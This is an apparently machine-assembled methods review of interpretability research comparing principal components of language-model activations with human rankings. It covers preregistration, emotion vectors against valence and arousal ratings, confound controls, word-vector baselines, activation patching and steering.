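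### What a preregistration has to name

A preregistration is a dated plan that the analyst writes before seeing the results. Fixing the layer alone is not enough, since an analyst could still try three components or drop an awkward item. Suppose someone wants to test whether PC1 orders 40 animals by size:

| Choice | What the plan could state | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Items | These 40 animals, 100 texts each, none left out | Dropping animals that do not fit |
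| Ranking | Average adult body mass from a named reference work | Switching to length or height |
| Pooling | Average over all tokens except the first | Trying the last token as well |
| Component | PC1 of the centred item vectors, no directions removed | Moving on to PC2 |
| Layer | Output of the 16th of 32 layers | Searching for the best layer |
| Test | Absolute Spearman's rho, 9,999 free shuffles, threshold 0.05 | Switching to a one-sided test |

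The layer needs an exact description because papers number layers differently. Barenholtz counts the input embeddings as layer 0, so "layer 14" would be the output of the 14th processing layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* counts the first processing layer as layer 0, so "layer 14" is the output of the 15th.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) fixed the data split, the layers, the method for building each direction and six predictions with numerical pass marks in advance. It saved this plan for each model in git, a version-control system, before computing any held-out result for that model. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) used a program that kept the sealed test data for two of its three studies locked unless the plan was in git and unmodified. It reports changing the plan for the remaining study seven minutes after saving it, following two brief trial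 runs. Authors can set the dates in a git record themselves, so a public registry gives outsiders stronger evidence of when a plan was saved.

A plan also offers little protection if the analyst already knows the result. For example, someone who has read that layer 20 of an open model matches a published ranking can preregister that layer and ranking, but the analysis will hardly be a new test.

A preregistered study can include exploratory analyses as long as readers can tell which are which. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or an afterthought whose rule the researchers wrote down before seeing its result. Shi and colleagues list every preregistered prediction, including those that failed, and report results at the middle and last layers alongside the maximum over all layers. A study of a concept axis can likewise report rho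 at the pre-specified layer as the main result and plot it for all the others, so that readers can see whether the chosen layer is typical.

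## Emotion vectors against human ratings of valence and arousal

Researchers have compared principal components with human ratings more often for emotion than for any other concept. In 2026, several groups made this comparison for valence and arousal. They used different models, texts, ratings and layers, so their results show how much the outcome depends on each choice.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 1977 ratings

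Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues published the first of these comparisons, *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, in April 2026. They studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Hollowell, who later repeated the work, the original study used 205,200 short stories, 12 for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.

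The researchers took Claude's activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They averaged these from the 50th token of each story onwards, because the emotion is usually clear by then, and subtracted the grand mean. They also removed nuisance directions, which they found by running PCA on activations from emotionally neutral dialogues and keeping enough components to explain half the variance.

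The human ratings came from Russell and Mehrabian, who had 300 people rate 151 emotion terms on scales between opposite adjectives. This gave each term a score for pleasure (now usually called valence), arousal and dominance. For the 45 terms that also appear among the 171 emotions, the Pearson correlation was 0.81 between PC1 and valence and 0.66 between PC2 and arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues ran no permutation test, but with 45 emotions, a correlation as high as 0.66 would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

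The correlation of 0.81 is less informative about fine distinctions, because separating pleasant from unpleasant emotions is enough to give a rank correlation of about 0.75. In the published plot, the most pleasant emotions also form a cluster visibly separated from the rest. Hollowell points out in the replication that such a gap can raise a linear correlation without improving the order.

### The replication on Gemma 2 27B

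Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories or code, so Hollowell had Claude write the same number of new stories from the same prompt. Hollowell ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. Layer 31 is about two-thirds of the way through Gemma's 46 layers.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | 95% interval for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
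| PC1's share of the variance | about 27% | 26.7% | |
| PC2's share of the variance | about 14% | 13.4% | |
| PC1 with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.85 |
| PC2 with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.80 |

The intervals come from 10,000 bootstrap draws of the 45 emotions. In a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles, no shuffle produced a correlation as strong as either observed one, so both p-values are about 0.0002, the smallest the test can give. Hollowell set the components' signs using anchor emotions such as "cheerful" and "miserable", chosen before any comparison with the ratings. If the shuffles did not apply the same sign rule, the p-values should be about twice as large, which is still too small to matter in practice. PC1 correlated at only −0.13 with arousal, and PC2 at −0.02 with valence, so the two components are not just different mixtures of valence and arousal.

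Claude's correlations both lie inside Gemma's intervals, and Hollowell concludes that the differences could be sampling variation. This comparison is a weak test for a difference because both models have scores for the same 45 emotions, so a set of words that happens to suit the ratings would raise both correlations together. Resampling the emotions for both models at once would be more sensitive, but it needs Claude's individual scores, which are unpublished.

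### Choosing among Gemma's layers

Hollowell also repeated the analysis at all 46 layers. The table gives averages over groups of layers. For arousal, the averages in the first three rows ignore the sign of the correlation.

| Layers | PC1's share | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 29% | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 35% | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 29% | 0.685 | 0.272 |
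| 27–34 | 27% | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 27% | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 32% | 0.648 | 0.646 |

For valence, picking the best layer would have changed little. The highest correlation was 0.749 at layer 34, compared with 0.720 at the pre-specified layer 31, a difference of about a tenth of the width of the confidence interval. The similarities among the 171 emotions are almost identical across layers 27 to 34, so no layer in that range was likely to give a higher correlation than its neighbours by chance.

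The p-value would also have stayed below 0.05 after correcting for a search. A Bonferroni correction raises it from 0.0002 to about 0.009 for a search over the 46 layers, and to about 0.03 for a search over the first three components at every layer.

PC1's share of the variance is a poor guide to the best layer. It peaks at 43% at layer 10, where PC1 matches valence much less well than in later layers. The close agreement with Claude's 27% therefore depends on reading Gemma at a similar relative depth.

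Arousal is much less stable across layers. With the sign fixed by the anchors, PC2's correlation with arousal was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It was consistently positive only from layer 27 on, and peaked at 0.74 at layer 38. An analyst who looked only at absolute values would miss these sign changes and might conclude that the model had a weak arousal axis from the early layers.

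PC3 helps explain the reversals. At layer 31 it accounts for 11.6% of the variance, close enough to PC2's 13.4% for the two to mix. At layer 26, the best combination of PC2 and PC3 had a correlation of 0.71 with arousal, while PC2 alone reached 0.41 in absolute value. At layer 31 the figures were 0.75 and 0.67. So the plane of PC2 and PC3 contained information about arousal before PC2 itself lined up with arousal. Using the ratings to choose the best combination inflates its correlation slightly, but not enough to explain the gap at layer 26.

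### Which emotions go into the PCA

Hollowell ran PCA on all 171 emotions, then computed the correlations using only the 45 rated ones. When Hollowell ran PCA on those 45 alone, arousal no longer appeared on PC2. The activations for the 45 emotions were the same in both analyses, but in the first, the other 126 emotions also helped determine the directions of greatest variance.

This explains an apparent disagreement with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used 27 emotions. In three assistant models, it found a single component that correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but none that correlated with arousal above 0.54. Hollowell drew random sets of 27 emotions from the 171 and repeated the PCA on each. In about two-thirds of the sets, PC2 was no longer the arousal component. Its median correlation with arousal was 0.43, and the middle half of the correlations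 fell between 0.19 and 0.65.

Combining several components to fit the arousal ratings gave a correlation of 0.89 in Gemma and 0.87 in the work by Sun and colleagues. These figures suggest that arousal is present but spread over several components. They are not comparable with the 0.67 for PC2, because the combined axis was fitted to the ratings.

Sun and colleagues also placed 44,728 single words on their axes and compared the positions with NRC-VAD, a large collection of human ratings of English words. The best correlations across layers were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Both had p-values below 10⁻¹⁶, although a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in arousal. The researchers suggest that arousal depends more on the situation, which a single word does not supply.

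Hollowell counts valence as replicated but not arousal, even though Gemma's correlation is closer to Claude's for arousal than for valence. This is because Hollowell also requires an axis to hold up across depths and sets of emotions. That requirement is stricter than a low p-value at one layer, and it changed the conclusion for arousal.

### How much the words themselves explain

A story about grief contains different words from a story about joy, even if neither names the emotion. To find out how far word choice explains the match with human ratings, Hollowell built a second set of emotion vectors from Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. Hollowell averaged the embeddings over the same stories and tokens, and took the nuisance directions from the embeddings of the neutral dialogues. An embedding does not depend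 on the surrounding text, so these vectors reflect only which tokens appear and how often.

| | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| PC2 with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The embeddings are a much stricter baseline than shuffled ratings. Their PC1 explains 23% of the variation in valence ratings, and layer 31's explains 52% (these are the squared correlations). By this measure, nearly half of the agreement at layer 31 is available from vocabulary before the model processes the text. This does not prove that layer 31 merely passes on what was in the embeddings, because the two directions might still differ.

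Arousal, the less stable axis, shows the opposite pattern. A correlation of 0.18 across 45 emotions is well within the range of chance, so word choice explains less of arousal than of valence. The match at layer 31 comes almost entirely from the processing before that layer.

### Other models and other stories

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) varied both which model read the stories and which model wrote them. The two models were Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, and Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42. Each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then read both sets. The human ratings came from NRC-VAD. The table gives the highest correlation across layers, with the layer in brackets.

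| Model | Author of the stories | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 (23) | 0.17 (18) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 (31) | 0.45 (26) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 (13) | 0.21 (40) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 (16) | 0.41 (31) |

The valence correlations are far too high to be explained by choosing among layers, but the arousal correlations for Apertus's stories could be. Hollowell found NRC-VAD ratings for 161 of the 171 emotions. With 161 emotions and a component unrelated to arousal, the best absolute correlation among 31 to 40 independent layers would average about 0.19, close to the observed 0.17 and 0.21. Real layers are not independent, so the chance level would be somewhat lower, but these two results are still weak evidence of an arousal axis.

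The correlations for valence peaked at similar values in the two models but followed opposite patterns across layers. In Apertus-8B, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the model and passed 0.60 at layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B, it was high in the early layers and then fell sharply. With Apertus's stories, Gemma's correlation was near zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers.

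The two-thirds rule would therefore have worked well for Apertus-8B, where it selects layer 21, but badly for Gemma-4-E4B, where it selects layer 28. An analyst who tested only layer 28 in Gemma-4-E4B might have concluded that the model had no valence axis, although a plot of all the layers would have shown one.

The model may still hold information about valence after the collapse. Linear CKA similarity was at least 0.73 between any two layers of Gemma-4-E4B, which Van der Ben and colleagues take as a sign that the information survives. Valence may have moved from PC1 to another component, as arousal does in Gemma 2, but similarity in the layers' overall arrangement can't establish that on its own.

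For arousal, the correlations depended more on which model wrote the stories than on which model the vectors came from. In both Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma's stories gave correlations at least twice as high as the other set did, so the advantage can't come from each model understanding its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they haven't tested this. Each set also had only nine stories per emotion, compared with Hollowell's 1,200. The noisier averages would lower all the correlations, but they wouldn't explain a difference between two sets of equal size.

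### Six emotions in stories and pictures

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers only six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The researchers used three models that accept both text and images, and seven sources: three sets of stories, two collections of face photographs and two sets of generated images. They read each of the 21 combinations of model and source at about two-thirds of the model's depth.

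Across the 21 combinations, PC1's correlation with the 1977 valence ratings had a median of 0.90 and ranged from 0.47 to 0.98. PC2's correlation with arousal had a median of 0.58. These results look similar to or better than those for Claude, but high correlations are much easier to get by chance with only six items. With six items, a Pearson correlation has to reach 0.81 for a two-sided p-value of 0.05. The p-value is about 0.015 for a correlation of 0.90 and about 0.23 for 0.58.

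Xing and colleagues also chose the sign of each component to agree with the human ratings. With six items and no real link, that alone would give a median correlation of about 0.35. The 21 combinations are not independent tests, because they all use the same six emotions and the same ratings. Happiness is the only clearly pleasant emotion among the six, so an axis that mainly separated happiness from the rest could correlate well with the valence ratings.

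Because the sign of each component was chosen separately, PC2 in one model had a correlation of −0.92 with PC2 in another on one collection of photographs, as if the two ranked the emotions in opposite orders. But PC2's correlations with the arousal ratings were only 0.23 and 0.03 in these models, so the choice of sign was close to arbitrary. Reversing one sign would change the correlation between the models to 0.92 without bringing either closer to the human arousal ratings.

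Xing and colleagues call their comparison with human ratings descriptive because it covers only six emotions. Their data are better suited to comparing the effect of changing the source with the effect of changing the model. For each source and model, they computed the similarity between every pair of emotions, then measured the rank correlation between these sets of similarities. The median correlation was 0.95 between two models with the same source, but 0.66 between two sources in the same model. Much of the difference came from one collection of photographs, in which disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger. Like the results for Apertus and Gemma, this suggests that switching texts or images can change the geometry more than switching models.

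### A registered study of six Gemma 2 models

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) extended the replication to six versions of Gemma 2, a base model and an instruction-tuned model at each of three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). The instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow users' requests. Hollowell used the same stories for all six models and compared each model with the 1977 ratings at two-thirds depth.

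| Model | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 2B tuned | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9B tuned | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27B tuned | 0.772 | 0.578 |

All six models passed a test that Hollowell had set beforehand, which required both correlations to have a permutation p-value of 0.02 or less and the correlation for arousal to be weaker than the one for valence. The 27B base result was already known from the replication, so only five of the six results were new. The models also share a tokenizer and much of their training, so they provide less evidence than six unrelated models would.

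The preregistration went further and predicted how the results would change with size and tuning. It also set floors, the smallest differences that would count as meaningful. For correlations the floor was 0.15. These are the main predictions and results:

| Prediction | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of the variance rises with size | Fell by 4.9 points in base models and 4.6 in tuned ones | Significant in the opposite direction |
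| Arousal correlation rises with size | Rose by 0.17 and 0.22 | Above the floor but not significant (p = 0.24 and 0.20) |
| Tuning raises the valence correlation | Rose by 0.06 on average | Below the floor (p = 0.32) |
| Tuning raises the arousal correlation | Fell by 0.08 on average | Below the floor, in the opposite direction (p = 0.36) |
| Arousal leaves PC2 when the PCA uses only the 45 rated emotions | Happened in all six models | As predicted, but sensitive to the choice of ratings |

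The valence correlation barely changed with model size, rising by about 0.01 in both the base and the tuned models. So PC1 explained less of the variation among emotions in larger models but matched valence just as well.

The tests of correlation differences wrongly treated the two correlations as coming from separate sets of emotions, when both used the same 45. Hollowell later resampled the emotions for all the models together, which reduced the standard errors to about a quarter of what they had been. With this method, the rise in the arousal correlation with model size had p-values of about 0.00001 and 0.000001. Hollowell still reports the rise as a lead instead of a finding, because this analysis was not registered.

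The caution was justified because the result depended on a rounding choice. Two-thirds of the 2B model's 26 layers is 17.33, so the rule selected layer 17. Hollowell had also registered layer 18 as a check. In the 2B base model, the arousal correlation was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. With layer 18, the rise in correlation from 2B to 27B shrank from 0.168 to 0.012 in the base models and from 0.215 to 0.119 in the tuned ones. The resampling p-value became 0.50 for the base models but stayed at 0.0004 for the tuned ones.

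Fixing the layer in advance couldn't make the result at layer 17 representative. PC2 and PC3 together recover about as much arousal at every model size, so larger models may have more of it on PC2 without encoding more information about arousal overall.

For the last prediction in the table, the component that best matches arousal changes easily with the data used. With the 45 rated emotions, PC2 was the best match in none of the six models. But when Hollowell redrew the 45 emotions at random 1,000 times, PC2 was the best match in 25–36% of the draws, depending on the model. With 161 emotions and the NRC-VAD ratings, it was the best match in five models. With 126 emotions and ratings from Warriner and colleagues, it was the best match in two. The larger sets differ in both their ratings and their emotions, so these results can't show which is responsible.

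One registered comparison that did exceed its floor depended on a single layer. Hollowell measured how similar the emotion geometry was across seven layers in the second half of each model, and tuning appeared to make it more consistent. The effect came from layer 45, the last layer of the 27B base model, and disappeared when Hollowell left that layer out. The unusual geometry there was real, since it appeared again when Hollowell extracted the activations twice more, but it was not a general effect of tuning.

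Hollowell preregistered the floors and the predicted directions before collecting any data, but chose the exact form of some tests after measuring each model and before comparing the models. The paper discloses this, so readers can give those tests less weight than ones fully specified in advance.

### What holds across the studies

The match between PC1 and valence holds across the widest range of conditions. It appears in Claude, all six Gemma 2 models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with different stories and two sets of human ratings. The correlation is usually between 0.7 and 0.8 at a suitable layer, but that layer depends on the model, as the Gemma-4-E4B results show. Most of the evidence comes from stories that language models wrote, so it is less clear that human writing would produce the same axis.

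We can't make a comparable statement about PC2 and arousal, because their correlation changes with the layer, the stories, the emotions included in the PCA and the human ratings. For the same vectors from Gemma 2 27B, the correlation was 0.67 with the 1977 ratings, 0.64 with NRC-VAD and 0.50 with the ratings from Warriner and colleagues. A correlation of 0.67 in one study and 0.45 in another is therefore not evidence that the first model represents arousal better.

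Methods can differ greatly. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares models with one another rather than with human ratings. For each model, Jeong computed the similarity of every pair among 21 emotions, then correlated the resulting tables between models. When five families of models read the same passages under one procedure, the rank correlations were between 0.74 and 0.92. Jeong read each model at the layer where the emotions were most distinct from one another, so the choice of layer did not depend on the agreement being measured.

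Agreement was far lower between two procedures in the same model, one extracting emotions from passages the model reads and the other from text it writes. Their tables correlated at 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Within the writing procedure, varying eight choices reduced agreement to about 0.02–0.03 in both models. These choices included the number of prompts and samples, the layer, the token position and the way of centring the vectors.

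Even storing the model's weights less precisely, with every other setting unchanged, gave correlations of only 0.22 and 0.53 with the original tables. In the writing procedure, a small numerical change can alter the text the model produces, so some of the mismatch may come from different wording rather than from a change in how the model represents emotion.

If valence were the main source of variation in both tables, they should agree at least moderately, because pleasant emotions would be similar to one another in each. The correlation between the tables is only 0.02, so at least one of the procedures probably failed to recover a strong valence axis. One table might still capture valence well while the other is mostly noise, so we can't infer from the 0.02 how well either procedure would correlate with human ratings. Comparing each one with human ratings would show which failed.

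## What agreement with a ranking does not show

A concept direction can match a ranking because it tracks another property that happens to increase along that ranking. Even a direction that tracks the right concept may have no influence on what the model writes. A small p-value doesn't rule out either problem, so each needs a separate test.

### Why shuffling misses a confound

Suppose an analyst ranks 45 emotion words by pleasantness, and pleasantness correlates with word frequency at a rho of 0.6. An axis that ordered the words only by frequency would then also correlate with the pleasantness ranking at 0.6. Hardly any shuffled ranking would match the axis as well, because shuffling breaks the ranking's link with frequency. The p-value would therefore be far below 0.001. It would be correct, since the axis and the ranking are associated, but it wouldn't show why they are associated.

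Answer length, formality and similar wording can all cause the same problem.

### Partial rank correlation

If the analyst can measure the suspected confound, partial rank correlation estimates how well the axis and the ranking agree once the confound is held constant. With x for the scores, y for the ranking and z for the confound,

ρ(xy·z) = (ρ(xy) − ρ(xz)ρ(yz)) / √((1 − ρ(xz)²)(1 − ρ(yz)²))

Suppose the axis has a correlation of 0.6 with the ranking. If frequency has a correlation of 0.8 with the axis and 0.75 with the ranking, the partial correlation between the axis and the ranking, controlling for frequency, is zero. If frequency instead has a correlation of 0.5 with each, the partial correlation is 0.47.

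Controlling for a noisy measure of the confound removes only part of its effect. Suppose the axis is a pure measure of frequency, but the analyst's word counts have a reliability of only 0.7. The counts then correlate at 0.84 with the axis and 0.50 with the ranking, and the partial correlation between the axis and the ranking is 0.38 instead of zero. With 45 words, the p-value is about 0.01. An analyst can also control for too much. If the axis is being tested for animal size, controlling for how often texts call each animal "huge" will remove most of a genuine match.

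Robbani used this control in the study of demographic groups. The prompts differed only in the words that named each group, and groups with similar names often hold similar opinions. Robbani measured word similarity with a small sentence encoder, a separate network that turns phrases into lists of numbers. The table gives the results for head 16 in layer 11.

| Attributes | Words and survey | Head and survey | Head and survey, controlling for words |
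|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Religion and party | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Race and party | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Race and ideology | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Race and religion | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

For education and income, word similarity alone predicted the survey results almost as well as the head's distances did. The partial correlation formula implies that the head's distances correlated with word similarity at roughly 0.8 or more, which is higher than their correlation with the survey. The partial correlation of 0.35 is still significant, as are the others except the one for race and religion (p = 0.056).

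These figures depend on how Robbani measured wording. Using the full prompt sentence instead of the attribute values raised the match from wording alone for age and party from 0.39 to as much as 0.64. The encoder also learned from large amounts of text, so it may encode some information about which groups think alike. Controlling for wording could then remove part of what the head represents.

### What word vectors can do alone

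Another control is to repeat the analysis with a much simpler system, such as static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. The analyst represents a name or a story by averaging the vectors of its words, which ignores their order. Hollowell's test with Gemma's token embeddings was a baseline of this kind for emotion.

Barenholtz applied static embeddings to several published results. In one of them, Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes on Llama 2 to predict the coordinates of about 40,000 places and the death years of about 38,000 historical figures from their names. They described such representations as basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz's table of results includes the share of variance that each kind of representation explained on held-out names:

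| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| One static vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Word vectors reflect regional habits of language without containing a map. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and the names of western places had vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

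Llama's advantage over the word vectors came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country explains 96–97% of the variance. Within countries, predicted and true latitude correlated at 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. Grouping has the same effect here as it did with the pleasant and unpleasant emotion words.

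Barenholtz also tested the common safeguard of using stories that never name the emotion they express. Averaged word vectors still identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of held-out stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Using only the vector for each emotion's name, with no stories to learn from, identified the right emotion for 28–33%.

Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words, but does not claim that language models lack world models. The comparison also favours the Wikipedia vectors, because they come from the same source as the datasets and each belongs to an already identified entity, whereas Llama must disambiguate names such as Paris, which several places share.

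### The pain axis

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a direction in each of 25 open models from 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 controls. The controls covered fear, other negative emotions and neutral events. Barenholtz found that word vectors could also separate the pain sentences from the controls. Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own comparison in a later version of the paper and got nearly the same result, with a pain sentence scoring above a control 84–88% of the time.

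The researchers argue that separating the sentences is easy, and that word vectors fail to reproduce the axis's other properties. The cosine similarity between an axis built from rigid sentence templates and one built from freer wording averaged 0.61 in the language models but 0.14 to 0.30 in the word vectors. The researchers also scored 420 short conversations. Those in which a user mistreated the model scored 1.03 standard deviations above those in which the user was suffering. In four sets of word vectors, this gap was 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44.

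From this they conclude that statistical correlations between words can't account for the axis. That conclusion is too broad, because the test covers only averages of fixed word vectors. A language model can also learn how words are used in context and in a particular order. Barenholtz treats fixed vectors as a lower bound on what word associations can do.

A test with nearly identical wording gives better evidence. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 hostile conversations so that users insulted themselves in the same words, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", for example. Average scores in the three categories fell from between 0.25 and 0.70 to between −0.15 and 0.19, and each category fell in at least 22 of the 25 models. Vocabulary can't explain that drop, but the axis might measure hostility towards the listener instead of pain. Conversations about a user's physical pain scored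 lowest of all 21 categories, below casual chat. The researchers suggest that physical pain is the least central kind of pain in the models' representations, but a hostility axis would probably also give these conversations a low score.

### Rival rankings, random directions and untrained models

An analyst can test a rival name for the direction by ranking the same items on the rival concept. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that social scale still correlates with authority, institutional vocabulary, abstraction and time horizon. If ranking their 75 roles by authority gave almost the same order as ranking them by scale, no axis could match one ranking much better than the other. Separating the two concepts requires items that rank high on one and low on the other, such as a prison warden, who has great authority over a few hundred people, and a junior analyst at a global climate organisation,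 who has little authority but works on a worldwide problem.

Qin and colleagues checked whether the type of job title could explain the order. Generic roles such as "worried parent" are concentrated at the bottom of their ranking and formal titles at the top. Among the 28 generic roles, which are all on levels 1 and 2, rho was 0.864 in both models. This is the highest value possible when the roles are split 15 to 13 between two levels, so the axis separated them perfectly. Among the remaining roles, rho was 0.81. The type of title therefore can't explain the whole order.

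A low cosine similarity with a rival axis can be misleading. Tagliabue and colleagues found that their pain axis had a similarity of only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, but they had built it by subtracting the average of controls that included sentences about both. When they built all the axes against neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

Comparison with random directions tests whether the chosen location is special. Robbani compared attention heads with random projections of the residual stream, using the same number of dimensions and the same held-out selection for both. For religion and party, the best head scored 0.44 and the best random projection 0.18. For education and income, the scores were 0.54 and 0.49. Information about education and income is therefore so widespread that a good match on those attributes is little reason to single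 out one head.

A copy of the model with random weights has learned nothing about the concept, but when given the same text, its activations can still reflect length and repeated words. If its axis matches the ranking as well as the trained model's does, the match probably comes from the input. This check is worth running because components of a randomly initialised BERT have correlated with film-review sentiment.

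### Can a model inherit a concept from word statistics?

One reply to these baselines is that word statistics are a legitimate source of concepts. Language models learn from text, and people also learn much of what they know about distant places by reading. If words for pleasant emotions appear in similar contexts, a model can learn an order of pleasantness from those contexts, and that order can be correct even if a simpler system can learn it too.

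Agreement with a ranking is good evidence that the model's activations order emotions by pleasantness, but weaker evidence that the model represents how a character feels, beyond the words in the story. The difference matters for a monitor because people can describe a betrayal calmly or use cheerful words sarcastically. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose described location or date differs from what their names suggest. For emotion, an analyst could keep the wording almost constant and change one fact that alters how the character should feel.

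### Changing the identity in the prompt

An analyst can read information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether Mistral-7B uses such information, Robbani had it answer survey questions as members of different demographic groups and took its predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004 on average, less than 2% of the total prediction error of about 0.37. In a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the shift was 3.9% of the error.

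These percentages understate the effect because they compare it with the model's error rather than with the real difference between groups. On Robbani's example question, two age groups differed by 11 points, and changing the identity moved the prediction by 1.7 points. That is about 15% of the gap, which is still far from full use of the information.

Some of the match with the survey is also lost before the model answers. Robbani measured this match on prompts that contained only an identity. When the prompt also contained an opinion question, the match fell for five of the six pairs of attributes, including from 0.67 to 0.10 for the education and income pair and from 0.67 to 0.39 for the age and party pair.

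### Copying activations between prompts

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Robbani ran Mistral on a prompt about one group and replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in layer 11 with those from a prompt about another group, but only at the tokens that stated the identity. Robbani then measured whether the answers moved towards the second group's real answers. Each pair of attributes had 12 pairs of groups, with 20 questions for each. The match in the table is for held-out groups.

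| Attributes | Match with the survey | p-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Only the result for race and ideology remains significant after correction for multiple tests, although its match with the survey is the second weakest. Robbani concludes that the strength of the match does not determine how much the model uses the information.

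The p-values make the contrast look sharper than it is. Patching recovered 42% of the effect of a full identity swap for race and ideology, and 41% for age and party. The main difference was that the effect for race and ideology was more consistent across the 12 pairs of groups. With only six pairs of attributes, the test could also miss a moderate relationship between match and use. Patching one layer can miss information that the model stores in several places.

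Even when a concept can be read well from a head, patching that head may not change the answers as intended. Patching only head 16, whose distances matched the survey across all six pairs of attributes, never moved the answers significantly in the right direction. For race and religion, it did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs of groups.

### Steering along the Granularity Axis

Qin and colleagues found a clearer effect when they steered two models by adding a multiple of the Granularity Axis to the activations at layer 18 while the models wrote their answers. A separate language model rated the answers from 1, for individual concerns, to 5, for global ones. The broad prompts asked about policy problems such as housing costs, and the local ones asked, for example, how one renter should respond to a rent increase.

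| Model and prompts | Steered towards small scale | Not steered | Steered towards large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, local | 1.58 | 2.00 | 3.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, broad | 3.13 | 4.53 | 4.90 |
| Qwen3-8B, local | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, broad | 4.82 | 4.90 | 4.98 |

Random directions and the Assistant Axis did not reproduce these shifts. Human raters compared Llama's answers to the local prompts under the two directions of steering, and 86% of the time they picked the expected answer as the one larger in scale.

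There were only 12 local prompts. A language model drafted them, and the researchers revised them but kept no record of rejected candidates. However, the average rise for Llama was at least 1.09 whichever prompt was left out. The drop on Llama's broad prompts is less convincing, because 42.5% of the answers became repetitive or otherwise degenerate.

### Readable layers and useful layers

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested whether steering works best at the layer where a concept is easiest to read, using three speech-recognition models. They found directions that separated groups of speakers, then pushed the activations of a group with more transcription errors towards those of a group with fewer.

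Across Whisper's layers, a probe's accuracy at identifying gender had a rank correlation of 0.004 with how much steering reduced errors. In HuBERT, the same comparison for age gave 0.64. Probe accuracy can therefore help an analyst choose a layer in one model but not in another.

A large change in a probe's output can also have little practical effect. In Wav2Vec2, one intervention raised the share of men's recordings that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. The largest improvement in word error rate in the selected tests, from 11.96% to 11.27%, came from an intervention that raised the probe's rate less, from 2.8% to 47.2%. That test involved only 36 recordings.

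A drop in transcription errors is a demanding measure, since a model could use information about gender even if changing that information doesn't reduce its errors. Bourrel and colleagues also chose these settings after a wider search and did not test random directions, so the small improvements may not be specific to the speaker's group.

### Why steering does not prove natural use

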